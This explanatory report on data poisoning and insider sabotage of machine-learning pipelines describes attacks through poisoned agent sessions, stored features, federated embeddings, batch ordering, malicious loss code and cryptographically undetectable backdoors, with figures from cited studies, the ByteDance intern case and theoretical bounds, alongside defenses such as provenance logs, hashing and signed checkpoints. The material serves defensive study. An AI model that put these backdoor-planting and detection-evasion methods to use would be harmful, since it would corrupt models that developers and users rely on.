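With 200 poisoned examples, changing the tool's output worked as well as changing the training data. The hidden instruction also served as the trigger, so some of these successes might have happened without poisoning. Before training, the instruction alone worked 17% of the time in the retail test and 41% in the browsing test. Training on the poisoned sessions made a large difference. Further training that rewarded the directly poisoned agent for completing clean tasks improved its work but left the backdoor in place.

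The environment attack works only if the teacher visits the attacker's page, follows the instruction, and produces a session that the developer keeps. The researchers controlled how often the teacher encountered the hidden text, but a real outsider could not. Someone with write access to the stored examples could skip these steps and insert 100 poisoned examples directly. This doesn't always require an insider, since Boisvert and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as a data supplier.

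Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore holds better for stored post-training data than for the sources of that data. An outsider usually cannot edit a company's examples, but may be able to influence the users, suppliers, web pages and tools they come from. The insider's advantage is control over exactly which records enter training and how many.

Provenance records need to cover these sources as well. A useful record of an agent's session would list the pages and tools the teacher used, and a record of a vote would identify the account that cast it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each piece of synthetic data and examining data from outside suppliers with particular care. They also recommend logging every change to a dataset, so that investigators can trace poison back to the step that introduced it.

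Requiring a second person's approval means that whoever proposes a change cannot make it alone. At the furniture company, the engineer who edits the cleaning script would not also approve the edit or check the script's output. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many such measures slow down work, which discourages companies from adopting them. They also warn that senior executives can often override security controls, so a rule that constrains annotators and engineers may not stop the person who runs the company.

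## Access to stored features, training code and weights

Once the cleaning script has run, other people at the furniture company take over. One engineer looks after the stored feature vectors, another maintains the training code, and a third copies the trained weights to the mail server. Any of them could alter the spam filter without opening an email or changing a label.

### Feature stores

An administrator with write access to the whole feature store has the advantages of editing features directly. Other engineers may maintain only a single column, which holds one feature for every record, such as a score for each sender's past reliability.

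Write access to one column of stored features can be enough for either a targeted or an indiscriminate attack. Suppose an engineer who can read a spam filter's training labels gives every spam message in the training set a score of 0 and every legitimate one a score of 1. The filter learns to rely on this column because it predicts the labels perfectly. If the engineer also supplies the scores for new mail, they can send a rival's order to the junk folder by giving it a 0. If they can write only to the training records, the attack is indiscriminate, because the genuine scores for new mail don't follow the planted pattern and the filter makes mistakes on mail in general. A held-out test won't reveal either attack if the engineer also filled in the scores for the test messages.

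The evidence for such attacks is indirect, because Lu and colleagues didn't test their poisoned vectors on a working feature store.

Recomputing the features can expose the planted scores. This check is most useful when the company does it routinely, rebuilding the vectors for each important training run on a system that the feature store's maintainers cannot write to. Hiding the labels from those maintainers also helps, because the engineer in the example needed them to plant the pattern.

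### Vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different columns about the same people train one model together without exchanging raw data. Suppose the furniture company wants to predict which customers will pay late. It has records of who paid late, a bank has their account histories, and a courier has their delivery records. The bank and the courier each run a network on their own data and send the furniture company only the feature vector, called an embedding. The furniture company joins the embeddings, makes a prediction with its own classifier, and sends back the gradients that its partners need to improve their networks.

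A bank employee working on the project may be able to read the bank's data, its network and the gradients, but not the labels, the courier's data or the classifier. They may also be able to write any embedding during training and when the finished model is in use, so they wouldn't need to find a real customer whose data would produce a backdoor's trigger.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests nine published backdoor attacks from this position, all in the same system. Earlier studies had relied on artificial splits of datasets such as CIFAR-10. This one adds five datasets whose columns divide naturally between partners. The table shows how often a triggered input received the answer the attacker wanted, averaged over the possible target classes.

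| Dataset | Classes | One divided by the number of classes | Average of nine attacks | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 4 | 25% | 37.33% | 7.92% | 100% |
| KUHAR | 18 | 5.6% | 20.48% | 0.04% | 72.11% |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 20% | 49.48% | 20.38% | 98.84% |
| Vehicle | 3 | 33.3% | 73.68% | 33.33% | 96.19% |
| NUSWIDE | 2 | 50% | 82.80% | 49.86% | 99.97% |

The highest average success rates come from the datasets with the fewest classes, where success is the weakest evidence that a backdoor works. With two classes, a model that ignores the trigger can still give the attacker's chosen answer about half the time, and the weakest attack on NUSWIDE did no better. Some attempted backdoors instead lowered the model's overall accuracy. On KUHAR, the VILLAIN attack reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs from 62.93% to 12.43% and almost never produced the chosen answer.

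Attacks that put the trigger directly into the embedding tended to do better than attacks that changed the partner's raw data. On the Satellite data, they did better whether the attacker supplied half of the classifier's inputs or only a sixteenth. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because a trigger in the raw data weakens as it passes through the partner's network.

They conclude that none of the nine attacks is practical, because each requires knowledge of the task that a partner wouldn't normally have, such as examples from the target class. An insider at the furniture company could supply that knowledge by leaking a few labels to the bank employee. Success would still be uncertain. One attack's success rate on the Vehicle data fell from 100% to 0% within two passes through the data, then returned to 100% two passes later.

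A partner can also behave honestly throughout training and send false embeddings only afterwards, as *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes. Because this exploratory attack begins after training, no check on training would detect it.

The furniture company can't recompute the bank's embeddings, because it has neither the bank's data nor its network, but it can look for unusual ones. When an attack worked well, a simple measure of how far each embedding lay from the rest separated poisoned from clean embeddings almost perfectly. The attackers hadn't designed their embeddings to evade this measure, so it might work less well against an attacker who expected it. None of eight existing defenses did all three of preserving ordinary accuracy, stopping the attacks and restoring the right answers. On KUHAR, one of them cut the average attack success rate from 20.48% to 6.18%, but also reduced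 the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs to 0.31%.

### The order of the training data

Training code usually divides the records at random into small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. A full pass through the data is called an epoch. The method works because the gradients of random batches average out to the gradient of the whole training set.

Each adjustment starts where the previous one ended, so the order of the records affects the result. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0, and train on four records with the values 0, 0, 10 and 10. Each record moves the weight halfway towards its value. The best fit is 5. If the records arrive in the order 0, 10, 0, 10, the weight ends at 6.25. In the order 0, 0, 10, 10 it ends at 7.5, and in the order 10, 10, 0, 0 it ends at 1.875.

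Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, isolated this effect for a network. After one epoch with step size η, the weights are approximately

w_end = w_start − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼ gₖ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same for any batch order. The double sum pairs each batch with the batches before it, so an attacker who controls the order can change it.

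In a data-ordering attack, malicious code sits between the stored data and the training program. It could be in the sampler (the code that picks the next records), the storage system or the operating system, so an engineer who maintains storage might have the necessary access without working on machine learning. During the first epoch, the malicious code trains a small stand-in model on the records as they pass. It then sorts later records by the stand-in's loss on each, without changing the stored data or labels.

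The table gives test accuracy with batches of 32 records. The ranges cover four ways of sorting.

| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.51% | 75.56% | 90.87% |
| Ordinary batches in a sorted sequence | 78.18–79.65% | 51.48–54.04% | 90.35–91.80% |
| Records sorted into new batches | 26.13–31.04% | 18.00–31.38% | 56.54–89.23% |

These figures come from the best point in each training run. For the image models in the last row, that was the first epoch, before the sorting began, and in nearly all later epochs they did little better than guessing. Rearranging whole batches had almost no effect on the text model. Even brief interference can have a lasting effect. When the attackers rearranged the batches in only the tenth epoch, an image model was still about 3 points worse at the hundredth.

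All of this is indiscriminate, and a held-out test would show most of it. Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors, which requires choosing the records to repeat or leave out. The code calculates the gradient that a batch of pictures with the trigger and the wrong label would produce, then looks for ordinary pictures that together produce nearly the same gradient. This resembles gradient matching, but the pictures are left unaltered.

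The results depended heavily on the trigger. With batches of 32 and a trigger that covered the whole picture, the network gave the attacker's answer 91% of the time if the attacker could read the model and 56% if not. With a trigger made of nine white lines, the figures were 34% and 18%, compared with 11% for a network trained normally. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The same method could also change the network's answer to a single picture within a few batches.

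Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from. For example, a second person can choose the seed, the number that determines a generator's random sequence. The training program then logs each record it receives, and anyone with the seed can work out the correct order and compare it with the log. The log should include a hash of each record's contents, because compromised storage could return a different record from the one requested. The comparison requires no retraining, so a company can check every batch.

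### The loss calculation

An engineer who maintains the code that computes the loss can plant a backdoor without seeing any data. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) assumes an attacker who knows the model's task and the general kind of data and model, but cannot see the training records, watch the code run or obtain the finished model. A contributor to a shared software library might be in this position.

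For each batch, the malicious code makes temporary copies of some inputs, adds the trigger, and gives them the attacker's label. It then replaces the ordinary loss with

ℓ = α₀ · ℓ_main + α₁ · ℓ_backdoor

ℓ_main is the loss on the real records and ℓ_backdoor the loss on the altered copies. The attacker can't know in advance how to weight the two, so the code recalculates α₀ and α₁ during training to keep either task from overwhelming the other. The copies exist only in memory. An auditor who examined the stored data would find nothing wrong with it.

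| Model's task | Trigger and effect | Ordinary accuracy, clean → backdoored | Backdoor accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | Nine pixels make it answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects | One pixel makes it answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | A pixel pattern makes it multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
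| Count faces | One pixel makes it identify four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | A director's name makes it answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The film-review backdoor works on any review that mentions the name, whoever wrote it. It is effectively an attack on a subpopulation, and the attacker doesn't need to do anything after training. The same access would also allow an indiscriminate attack. Code that raised the loss instead of lowering it would ruin the model, but the developer would soon notice.

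Code review is the main control. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular machine-learning libraries and found that the automated tests checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained), not its value. A better test uses cases with known answers. With squared error, for example, a spam score of 0.9 and a label of 0 must give a loss of 0.81. Malicious code might be inactive during a test, so a second person also has to read every change. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but only a developer who knows how much a normal run uses can notice this.

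Code review protects the model only if the approved code is the code that runs. At startup, a training job can check this by hashing its own code and every library it loads, then comparing the hashes with an approved list.

### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, a rumour spread on Chinese social media that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had sabotaged training on 8,000 graphics processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. PC Gamer's *Still cringing about your first internship?* reported that ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated but gave none of its own. In the translation that Futurism quotes, the company said the intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project but did not affect commercial projects or its large models.

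ByteDance had dismissed him in August. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources.

The court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. In a podcast that month, the former intern admitted using a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He said he was retaliating because that intern had been stopping other people's jobs.

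Former colleagues then published a much more serious account, alleging that the interference began in March 2024, lasted over four months and affected two projects, one of them a strategically important video generator. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their document as alleging interference with stored text features, the sampler and the code that updates the weights. These are one side's claims, and a judgment for breach of contract doesn't establish whether they are true. He had not responded to them when ifeng and Huxiu published their reports.

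The classification depends on whose account is right. If he only stopped jobs, he delayed the research without changing what any model learned, so it wasn't a causative attack. If his colleagues are right, it was an indiscriminate causative attack, because corrupted training would make a model worse at everything, and nobody has reported a trigger or a chosen input. It would still have been "targeted" in the sense Muñoz-González and colleagues use for attacks on a specific user or service, because it would have been aimed at particular people's projects. Chinese media call him the "poisoning intern", but only the alleged changes to stored features would count as poisoning, and the other alleged acts would be code tampering.

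The colleagues also describe which checks worked. The first project recovered after its lead researcher cleared the stored files, downloaded a fresh copy of the public model from its original source, and locked the permissions. An engineer discovered the tampering when he or she inspected a misbehaving machine and found a changed file in a standard library. Login records then narrowed the search. By then the team had spent about two months looking for causes such as faulty hardware, and the colleagues say the intern attended the troubleshooting meetings. If so, he could follow the investigation as it happened. Comparing library hashes at the start of each job could have shortened the investigation considerably.

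In a separate Beijing case, an engineer received a much heavier penalty for deleting data. He used an account whose access to a group of servers should have been removed. His command ran for 17 hours before it was stopped, erasing 89 terabytes of another department's files and halting its model training. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that the appeal court upheld his sentence of five years and ten months. Prosecutors said he wanted the storage space to run an acquaintance's model. He destroyed the data rather than poisoning it, and the relevant controls are backups and the prompt removal of old permissions.

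### Weights and undetectable backdoors

An insider who can read a model's weights doesn't need a stand-in model to prepare an attack. Write access to the weights lets an insider replace the model, such as a spam filter, with one they trained themselves, for either a targeted or an indiscriminate attack. If the replacement contains a backdoor, tests may never reveal it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can sometimes give it a backdoor that is undetectable in the cryptographic sense. This means that no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, except with negligible probability.

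"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a part that checks each input for a hidden valid signature. If there is one, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, but one who can examine the weights might notice the added part.

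Their stronger result does cover such a tester, but only for certain learning algorithms. These draw a set of features at random, leave them fixed, and train a simple classifier on top. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look random to everyone else, but contain a pattern that lets the attacker change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. Even someone with the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor in a reasonable time. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, as most cryptography does. The stronger result doesn't show that every neural network can hide a backdoor this way.

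Later work has clarified which kinds of access allow a hidden backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker whose only influence is through the labels of poisoned examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger, and S the labelled examples that teach the model this rule. Training on S gives a backdoored model, and checking whether the backdoor activates on an input x gives a copy of the rule:

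h(x) = B( Train(S), x )

B is 1 if the backdoor activates and 0 if not. A defender with a similar set of labelled examples, no larger than the attacker's, can run the same training and learn B just as accurately. If B is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the attacker to teach to the model.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

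The theorem assumes that the defender can read the weights and already has representative examples with and without the trigger. Finding those examples may be the hardest part, so the result doesn't mean that a developer will notice a backdoor. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs, control the randomness in training or write to the weights. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built a hidden backdoor directly into a model's weights. Batch-order backdoors are also excluded, because they replace random choices in training.

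### Signed checkpoints and repeatable runs

Training programs regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A company can have the training system sign each checkpoint and have the mail server reject any filter without a valid signature. An engineer would then need the secret key to swap the file on its way to the server. Like a hash, a signature detects only changes made after signing, so it doesn't protect against malicious training code or a person who can use the key.

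To check the training, the company can record the data, code, settings and seed that produced each checkpoint. Someone else can then repeat the training from one checkpoint on a separate system and see whether it produces the next. Results can differ slightly between machines, so the reviewer has to allow for small discrepancies, which might hide an attacker's changes if those are also small. Repeating only part of a run can also miss the attack. If an insider interfered with one epoch out of 100, repeating ten chosen at random has only a 10% chance of including it.

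Repeating the training run would not expose the random-number attack that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because the same tampered numbers would produce the same backdoored model and every checkpoint would match. Before training begins, the company has to generate the random numbers itself or have someone the trainer cannot influence generate them.

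## Does a targeted attack need more access than an indiscriminate one?

A security manager at the furniture company might reason as follows. Someone who wants to block a single order needs a lot of read access, because they have to know that order and often the filter too, but little write access, because they change only a few records. A vandal who wants to ruin the filter in general needs little read access and a lot of write access. Editing stored features is also more powerful than editing raw emails. A person's place in the pipeline therefore limits which attack they could be attempting, so the company can watch annotators for one kind of attack and engineers for the other.

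The conclusion doesn't follow, although each step has some truth in it. People at every stage could attempt either kind of attack, and what they can achieve depends on details beyond how much access they have.

### Knowing the target

A targeted attacker has to know something about the target, but this knowledge often comes from outside the pipeline. For example, next week's order for forty chairs isn't in the training set, so an engineer can't read it, whatever permissions they have inside the company. A rival who has seen the customer's request may be able to guess most of the order's wording. Similarly, a malware author has the target program on their own computer.

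Read access is more useful for learning about the model. Xu and colleagues note that targeted attacks prepared on a substitute model do much worse than attacks prepared with full knowledge. They also point out that computing their poisoning distance requires only a trained model's weights, not the training data. An insider who can read the weights could therefore use this distance to estimate which wrong answer would be easiest to cause.

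Indiscriminate attackers benefit from the same knowledge, and the strongest of them need more of it. Gradient cancelling, for example, requires the clean training data, whereas gradient matching, a targeted method, can ignore most of it. A dictionary attack on a spam filter requires almost no knowledge, and a dishonest annotator also needs almost none to mark every order from one customer as spam. How much an attacker must read depends at least as much on the method as on whether the attack is targeted.

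Backdoors further weaken the link between how targeted an attack is and how much read access it needs. The attacker invents the trigger, so they don't need to know any future input, and someone who writes malicious loss code can plant a backdoor without seeing any training records.

### General damage and the share of corrupted records

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how far an attacker can damage a model's average accuracy by controlling a given share of its training records. Each record has a chance η of coming from the attacker, who can put anything in it. The attacker also knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the state of the learning algorithm. The developer wants a model whose error on clean inputs is below ε. (Here ε is an error rate, whereas in gradient cancelling it was the ratio of poisoned to clean records.) Kearns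 and Li proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee this once

η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error of 5%, the threshold is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.76% of the records. Neither more data nor more computing power raises this threshold.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which can be illustrated with a spam filter. Suppose that enquiries from hotels make up 5% of the mail and all have the same feature vector. Suppose also that there are only two possible rules, which differ only in whether they classify hotel enquiries as spam. The attacker makes every record they control a mislabelled hotel enquiry. Out of 10,000 training records, about 9,048 are other mail, 476 are correctly labelled hotel enquiries, and 476 are the attacker's mislabelled copies.

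If the other rule were correct, an attacker could produce exactly the same mixture. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases, so whatever rule it learns for hotels will be wrong in one of them. That error misclassifies 5% of all mail. At the threshold, there is one malicious record for every 20 clean ones, also a ratio of 5%.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes a similar floor in several models of adversarial noise, where the lowest error that any algorithm can guarantee is roughly the corrupted share. An ideal learner can get fairly close to this floor. Kearns and Li showed that if there are finitely many possible rules and enough data, picking a rule that disagrees with the fewest records keeps the error below ε as long as η is less than ε/4. For an error of 5%, that is 1.25% of the records. The complexity of the rules affects how much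 data the developer needs, but not either threshold.

The security manager is therefore right that a vandal facing an ideal learner needs to control many records. Models that learn from only one class, such as a detector trained entirely on legitimate mail, are an exception. Kearns and Li studied rules that require certain yes-or-no features to be present and others to be absent. When such a rule is learned from one class only, with n features to choose from, the tolerable share of corrupted records falls below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the allowed error. With 11 features and an allowed error of 5%, that share is less than 0.5%.

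### Choosing which labels to change

The number of records an attacker can change is a poor measure of write access if it ignores who chooses the records. Diochnos first considers labels that flip at random. If a fraction η of the labels flip, a rule whose true error is R will disagree with the labels at the rate

η + R (1 − 2η)

With 20% of labels flipped, a perfect filter's predictions differ from 20% of the labels, and those of a filter with a true error of 10% differ from 26%. The better filter still looks better at any flip rate below one half, but the gap between good and bad filters shrinks, so the developer needs more data. In Diochnos's formula, the number of records needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many records as with no flipped labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

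A theorem by Robert Sloan, which Diochnos also presents, replaces the random flips with an adversary. The labels the adversary may change are still picked at random, but the adversary chooses which of those to change. The same number of records is still enough. This closely matches an annotator who receives a random 20% of the mail and lies about whatever they like. Honest colleagues label the other 80% of every kind of message, so most labels for each kind are correct.

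An attacker who picks the records can do much more damage. Diochnos gives an example in which changing slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces an error of at least ε. The attacker selects kinds of record that together make up a little over ε of the data and flips just over half the labels in each. Forcing a 5% error this way takes slightly more than 2.5% of the labels. Given enough data, an attacker who can mislabel a random 20% of the records can therefore do less general damage than one who chooses which 2.5% to mislabel.

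Picking records of the same kind requires read access, since the attacker has to find them. Write access alone may therefore not be enough for an effective indiscriminate attack on labels, because the attacker may also need to read many records and be free to choose among them. Assigning messages to annotators at random is thus a cheap precaution for the furniture company.

Random assignment protects a single order less well, because Sloan's theorem limits only the average error. Suppose the training set contains three messages similar to the target. An annotator who receives a random 20% of the mail has about a 10% chance of getting at least two of them, which is enough to make the wrong labels for that order outnumber the right ones. With a hundred similar messages, the chance of getting more than half is negligible.

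### Why knowing the target helps

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who sees the target test input as well as the training set, then replaces up to a share η of the training records. The learner doesn't know the target. Error here is the share of test inputs on which such an attacker could cause a mistake. It can be far larger than the share the model gets wrong after any one attack, because the attacker prepares different poison for each target.

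The lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to η × d, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of labels. A filter that marks as spam every message above some threshold score has a VC dimension of 1. It can give either label to a single message, but given two messages, it can never mark the lower-scoring one as spam and the other as legitimate. A linear classifier with k features has a VC dimension of k + 1, so one with two features has a VC dimension of 3.

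Hanneke and colleagues proved the result with an upper and a lower bound, assuming that some available rule is perfect on clean data. They built a learner whose error never exceeds 42ηd. For all but trivial sets of rules, they also found that every learner has an error of at least ηd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller, on some distribution of data. Below that 1% ceiling, both bounds are proportional to ηd, but the upper bound is 1,344 times the lower. With a VC dimension of 3 and one corrupted record in a thousand, the guaranteed error is somewhere between 0.009% and 12.6%.

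The lower bound comes from data with many rare kinds of input. In an example with 100,000 training records, an attacker can change 100 of them, and 99 small customers each send 0.05% of the mail, or 50 records. The rules can treat each customer independently, so records about one customer give no information about another. If the attacker relabels 26 of a customer's 50 records, the changed records outnumber the unchanged ones.

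An attacker who doesn't know the target has to commit the budget in advance, and it covers three customers, who together send 0.15% of the mail. An attacker who knows the target uses the budget on whichever customer sent it, so any message from the 99 customers is vulnerable, which is 4.95% of the mail. Knowing the target therefore makes 33 times as many messages vulnerable, with the same number of changes and the same permission to edit labels. In the actual proof, the attacker can relabel every copy of the target, so the learner has to guess.

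Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, explain the factor d with coins. If a dataset records tosses of d coins equally often, each coin accounts for 1/d of the records. An attacker who can corrupt a fraction η of the whole dataset can therefore corrupt a fraction ηd of one coin's tosses.

Chornomaz and colleagues also dropped the assumption that a perfect rule exists, since real messages can be ambiguous. The attacker can then add about √(dη) to the error, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is much worse for the developer when dη is small. For example, if dη is 0.0001, √(dη) is 0.01. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can roughly double the best achievable error of any learner that makes no random choices, so only a learner that makes random choices can keep the added error close to √(dη). If such a learner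 is suitably designed, an insider gains nothing from the extra access needed to read its random seed.

### When the corrupted share shrinks

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, had earlier asked whether learning is still possible when the attacker knows the test input. They didn't establish the ηd rate, but they found that the answer depends on how fast the number of corrupted records grows relative to the training set. If it grows more slowly, a learner with enough data can still reach any accuracy it could have reached without the attack.

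The method builds on the voting scheme of Levine and Feizi. Given m records, of which the attacker can change b, it trains √(b × m) classifiers on separate groups of records and takes a vote. With 10,000 records and 100 changes, there are 1,000 groups of 10 records, and the attacker can reach at most 10% of the groups. With 100 million records and 10,000 changes, there are a million groups of 100, and the attacker can reach at most 1%. As the dataset grows, each classifier gets more data and the attacker controls a smaller share of the votes.

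An attacker who can change a fixed share of the labels, however small, can sometimes make a classifier give the wrong answer for any point they choose. Gao and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers with data on two circles, one directly above the other. Points on the upper circle have one label and points on the lower circle have the other, so a horizontal boundary between the circles separates them. The attacker flips the labels in a short arc around the chosen point and in the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted boundary now fits the altered labels perfectly and misclassifies the chosen point.

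If the attacker controls 1% of the labels, the two arcs together hold only about 0.67% of the data, so the model still classifies nearly every input correctly. But the attacker could have targeted almost any point on either circle, so nearly every input is vulnerable, though any single attack affects only a small fraction of them.

Gao and colleagues' result does not conflict with the upper bound of 42ηd, which gives linear classifiers some protection when η is small, because the result covers learners that would become arbitrarily accurate on clean data. The learner that Hanneke and colleagues built would not, because it trains each voter on only about 1/(7η) records, however large the dataset becomes. When η is 0.1%, that is 143 records. This is too little data for a voter to learn fine detail, so the learner resists attacks that rely on fine detail but also misses genuine fine detail.

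Experiments support this. Gao and colleagues tried targeted poisoning on nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two types of neural network, and found that the methods with higher ordinary accuracy could be more vulnerable. They suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier to mislead them about one input. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to discourage close fitting, didn't help.

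### Features and raw data in the worst case

Someone who can edit feature vectors has more freedom than someone who edits raw data, but the attackers in the worst-case proofs don't need that extra freedom. The attacker in the proof of Kearns and Li's bound only sends more hotel enquiries, and the one in Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound only relabels existing records, so every vector they use belongs to a real message.

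The feature editor's advantage appears on less extreme data, and it seems to matter more for indiscriminate attacks. In the one-score filter, the advantage was much larger for causing general failure than for targeting a single email. With frozen image extractors, researchers measured a large advantage for general damage, but no comparable experiment has measured it for a single target.

### What the theorems leave out

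These bounds describe the best possible learner on the worst possible data, and a real company has neither. Its data may be much easier to learn from than 99 customers who have nothing in common, but its learner can do far worse than the ideal one. With 3% of the records malicious, Kearns and Li's bound puts the unavoidable error at about 3.1%, yet poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a linear classifier on the Enron emails by more than 30 percentage points. Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest records can be computationally hard, as Diochnos demonstrates even for rules that only require a certain set of words. Real training usually minimises a smooth loss instead, which a few extreme records can dominate.

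For neural networks, the targeted bounds are too loose to be useful. A network's VC dimension, d, tends to grow with its number of weights and can run into the millions. If d is a million and the attacker corrupts one record in 100,000, the upper bound exceeds 100% and the lower bound is only 1%. Experiments are more informative. Xu and colleagues found that some pictures resist even well-informed attackers with large budgets.

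The theory also doesn't establish how much read access a targeted attacker needs. Gao and colleagues and Hanneke and colleagues both assume the attacker can see the whole training set as well as the target, so their results don't show how much each helps on its own. In the example with small customers, an attacker would need to find one customer's 50 records but could ignore the other 99,950.

These results mostly don't cover backdoors either. Gao and colleagues' guarantee applies to inputs from the ordinary distribution, which almost never contain a secret trigger. It also requires a learner designed to resist the attack. Language-model developers normally train one model on all their data, without a vote among several models, so the guarantee doesn't conflict with the finding that 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor at every model size tested.

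The lower bounds still apply when a filter is added before training, because the filter and the training together form a learning algorithm. A check that uses outside information can do better than the bounds allow. For example, an employee could telephone a few of the hotels to find out which label is right.

These theorems all measure an attack by the share of records it corrupts, so their largest omission is changes to the training code, which may corrupt no records. An engineer can sabotage a model indiscriminately by reversing a sign in the loss calculation, without a large poison budget or any knowledge of the data, contrary to the manager's picture of such attacks.

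### Whether a person's stage limits their aims

The stage at which an insider works affects how many records they must change, how reliably an attack works and which checks might catch it, but it seldom rules out a targeted or an indiscriminate attack. Firm limits come from narrower permissions. For example, an annotator who can't choose their messages has trouble doing general damage. A collector who can only leave out legitimate mail can move the one-score filter's threshold only slightly. A feature-store engineer who can't change new inputs may be unable to use the trigger they planted.

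The company could therefore check whether each person can choose which records they change, find the records most like a particular input, influence the inputs that the finished model receives, and alter the test data. Two annotators with the same job title may have different access. An investigator likewise shouldn't infer the aim of an attack from the suspect's job.

The table pairs each aim with each kind of write access an insider might have. "Demonstrated" means researchers produced the effect in an experiment, often with extensive read access as well. "Proved" means a theorem establishes the attack under its assumptions, and "inferred" means the effect follows from other results but hasn't been tested directly. None of the 15 combinations is "unstudied", the remaining category, although few of the experiments involved a real organisation's pipeline.

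| Write access | Indiscriminate attack | Targeted attack on a known input | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Demonstrated: dictionary emails, unlearnable examples | Demonstrated: feature collision, gradient matching, StingRay | Demonstrated: 250 documents in language models, altered Windows programs |
| Labels | Demonstrated: random flips. Proved: chosen flips (Diochnos) | Proved: Gao and colleagues, Hanneke and colleagues. Demonstrated only for a whole class, the relabelled trucks | Demonstrated: FLIP |
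| Stored features | Demonstrated: poisoned vectors, though not in a working feature store | Inferred: copying the target's vector into a record with the wanted label | Demonstrated: feature triggers in malware detectors. The attacker must also get the trigger into new inputs |
| Training code | Demonstrated: sorted training data | Demonstrated: chosen batches that change the answer to one picture | Demonstrated: malicious loss code |
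| Weights | Demonstrated: overwriting a classifier with bad weights | Demonstrated as a measurement, not as an attack: the single training step in Xu and colleagues' poisoning distance | Proved: the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues |
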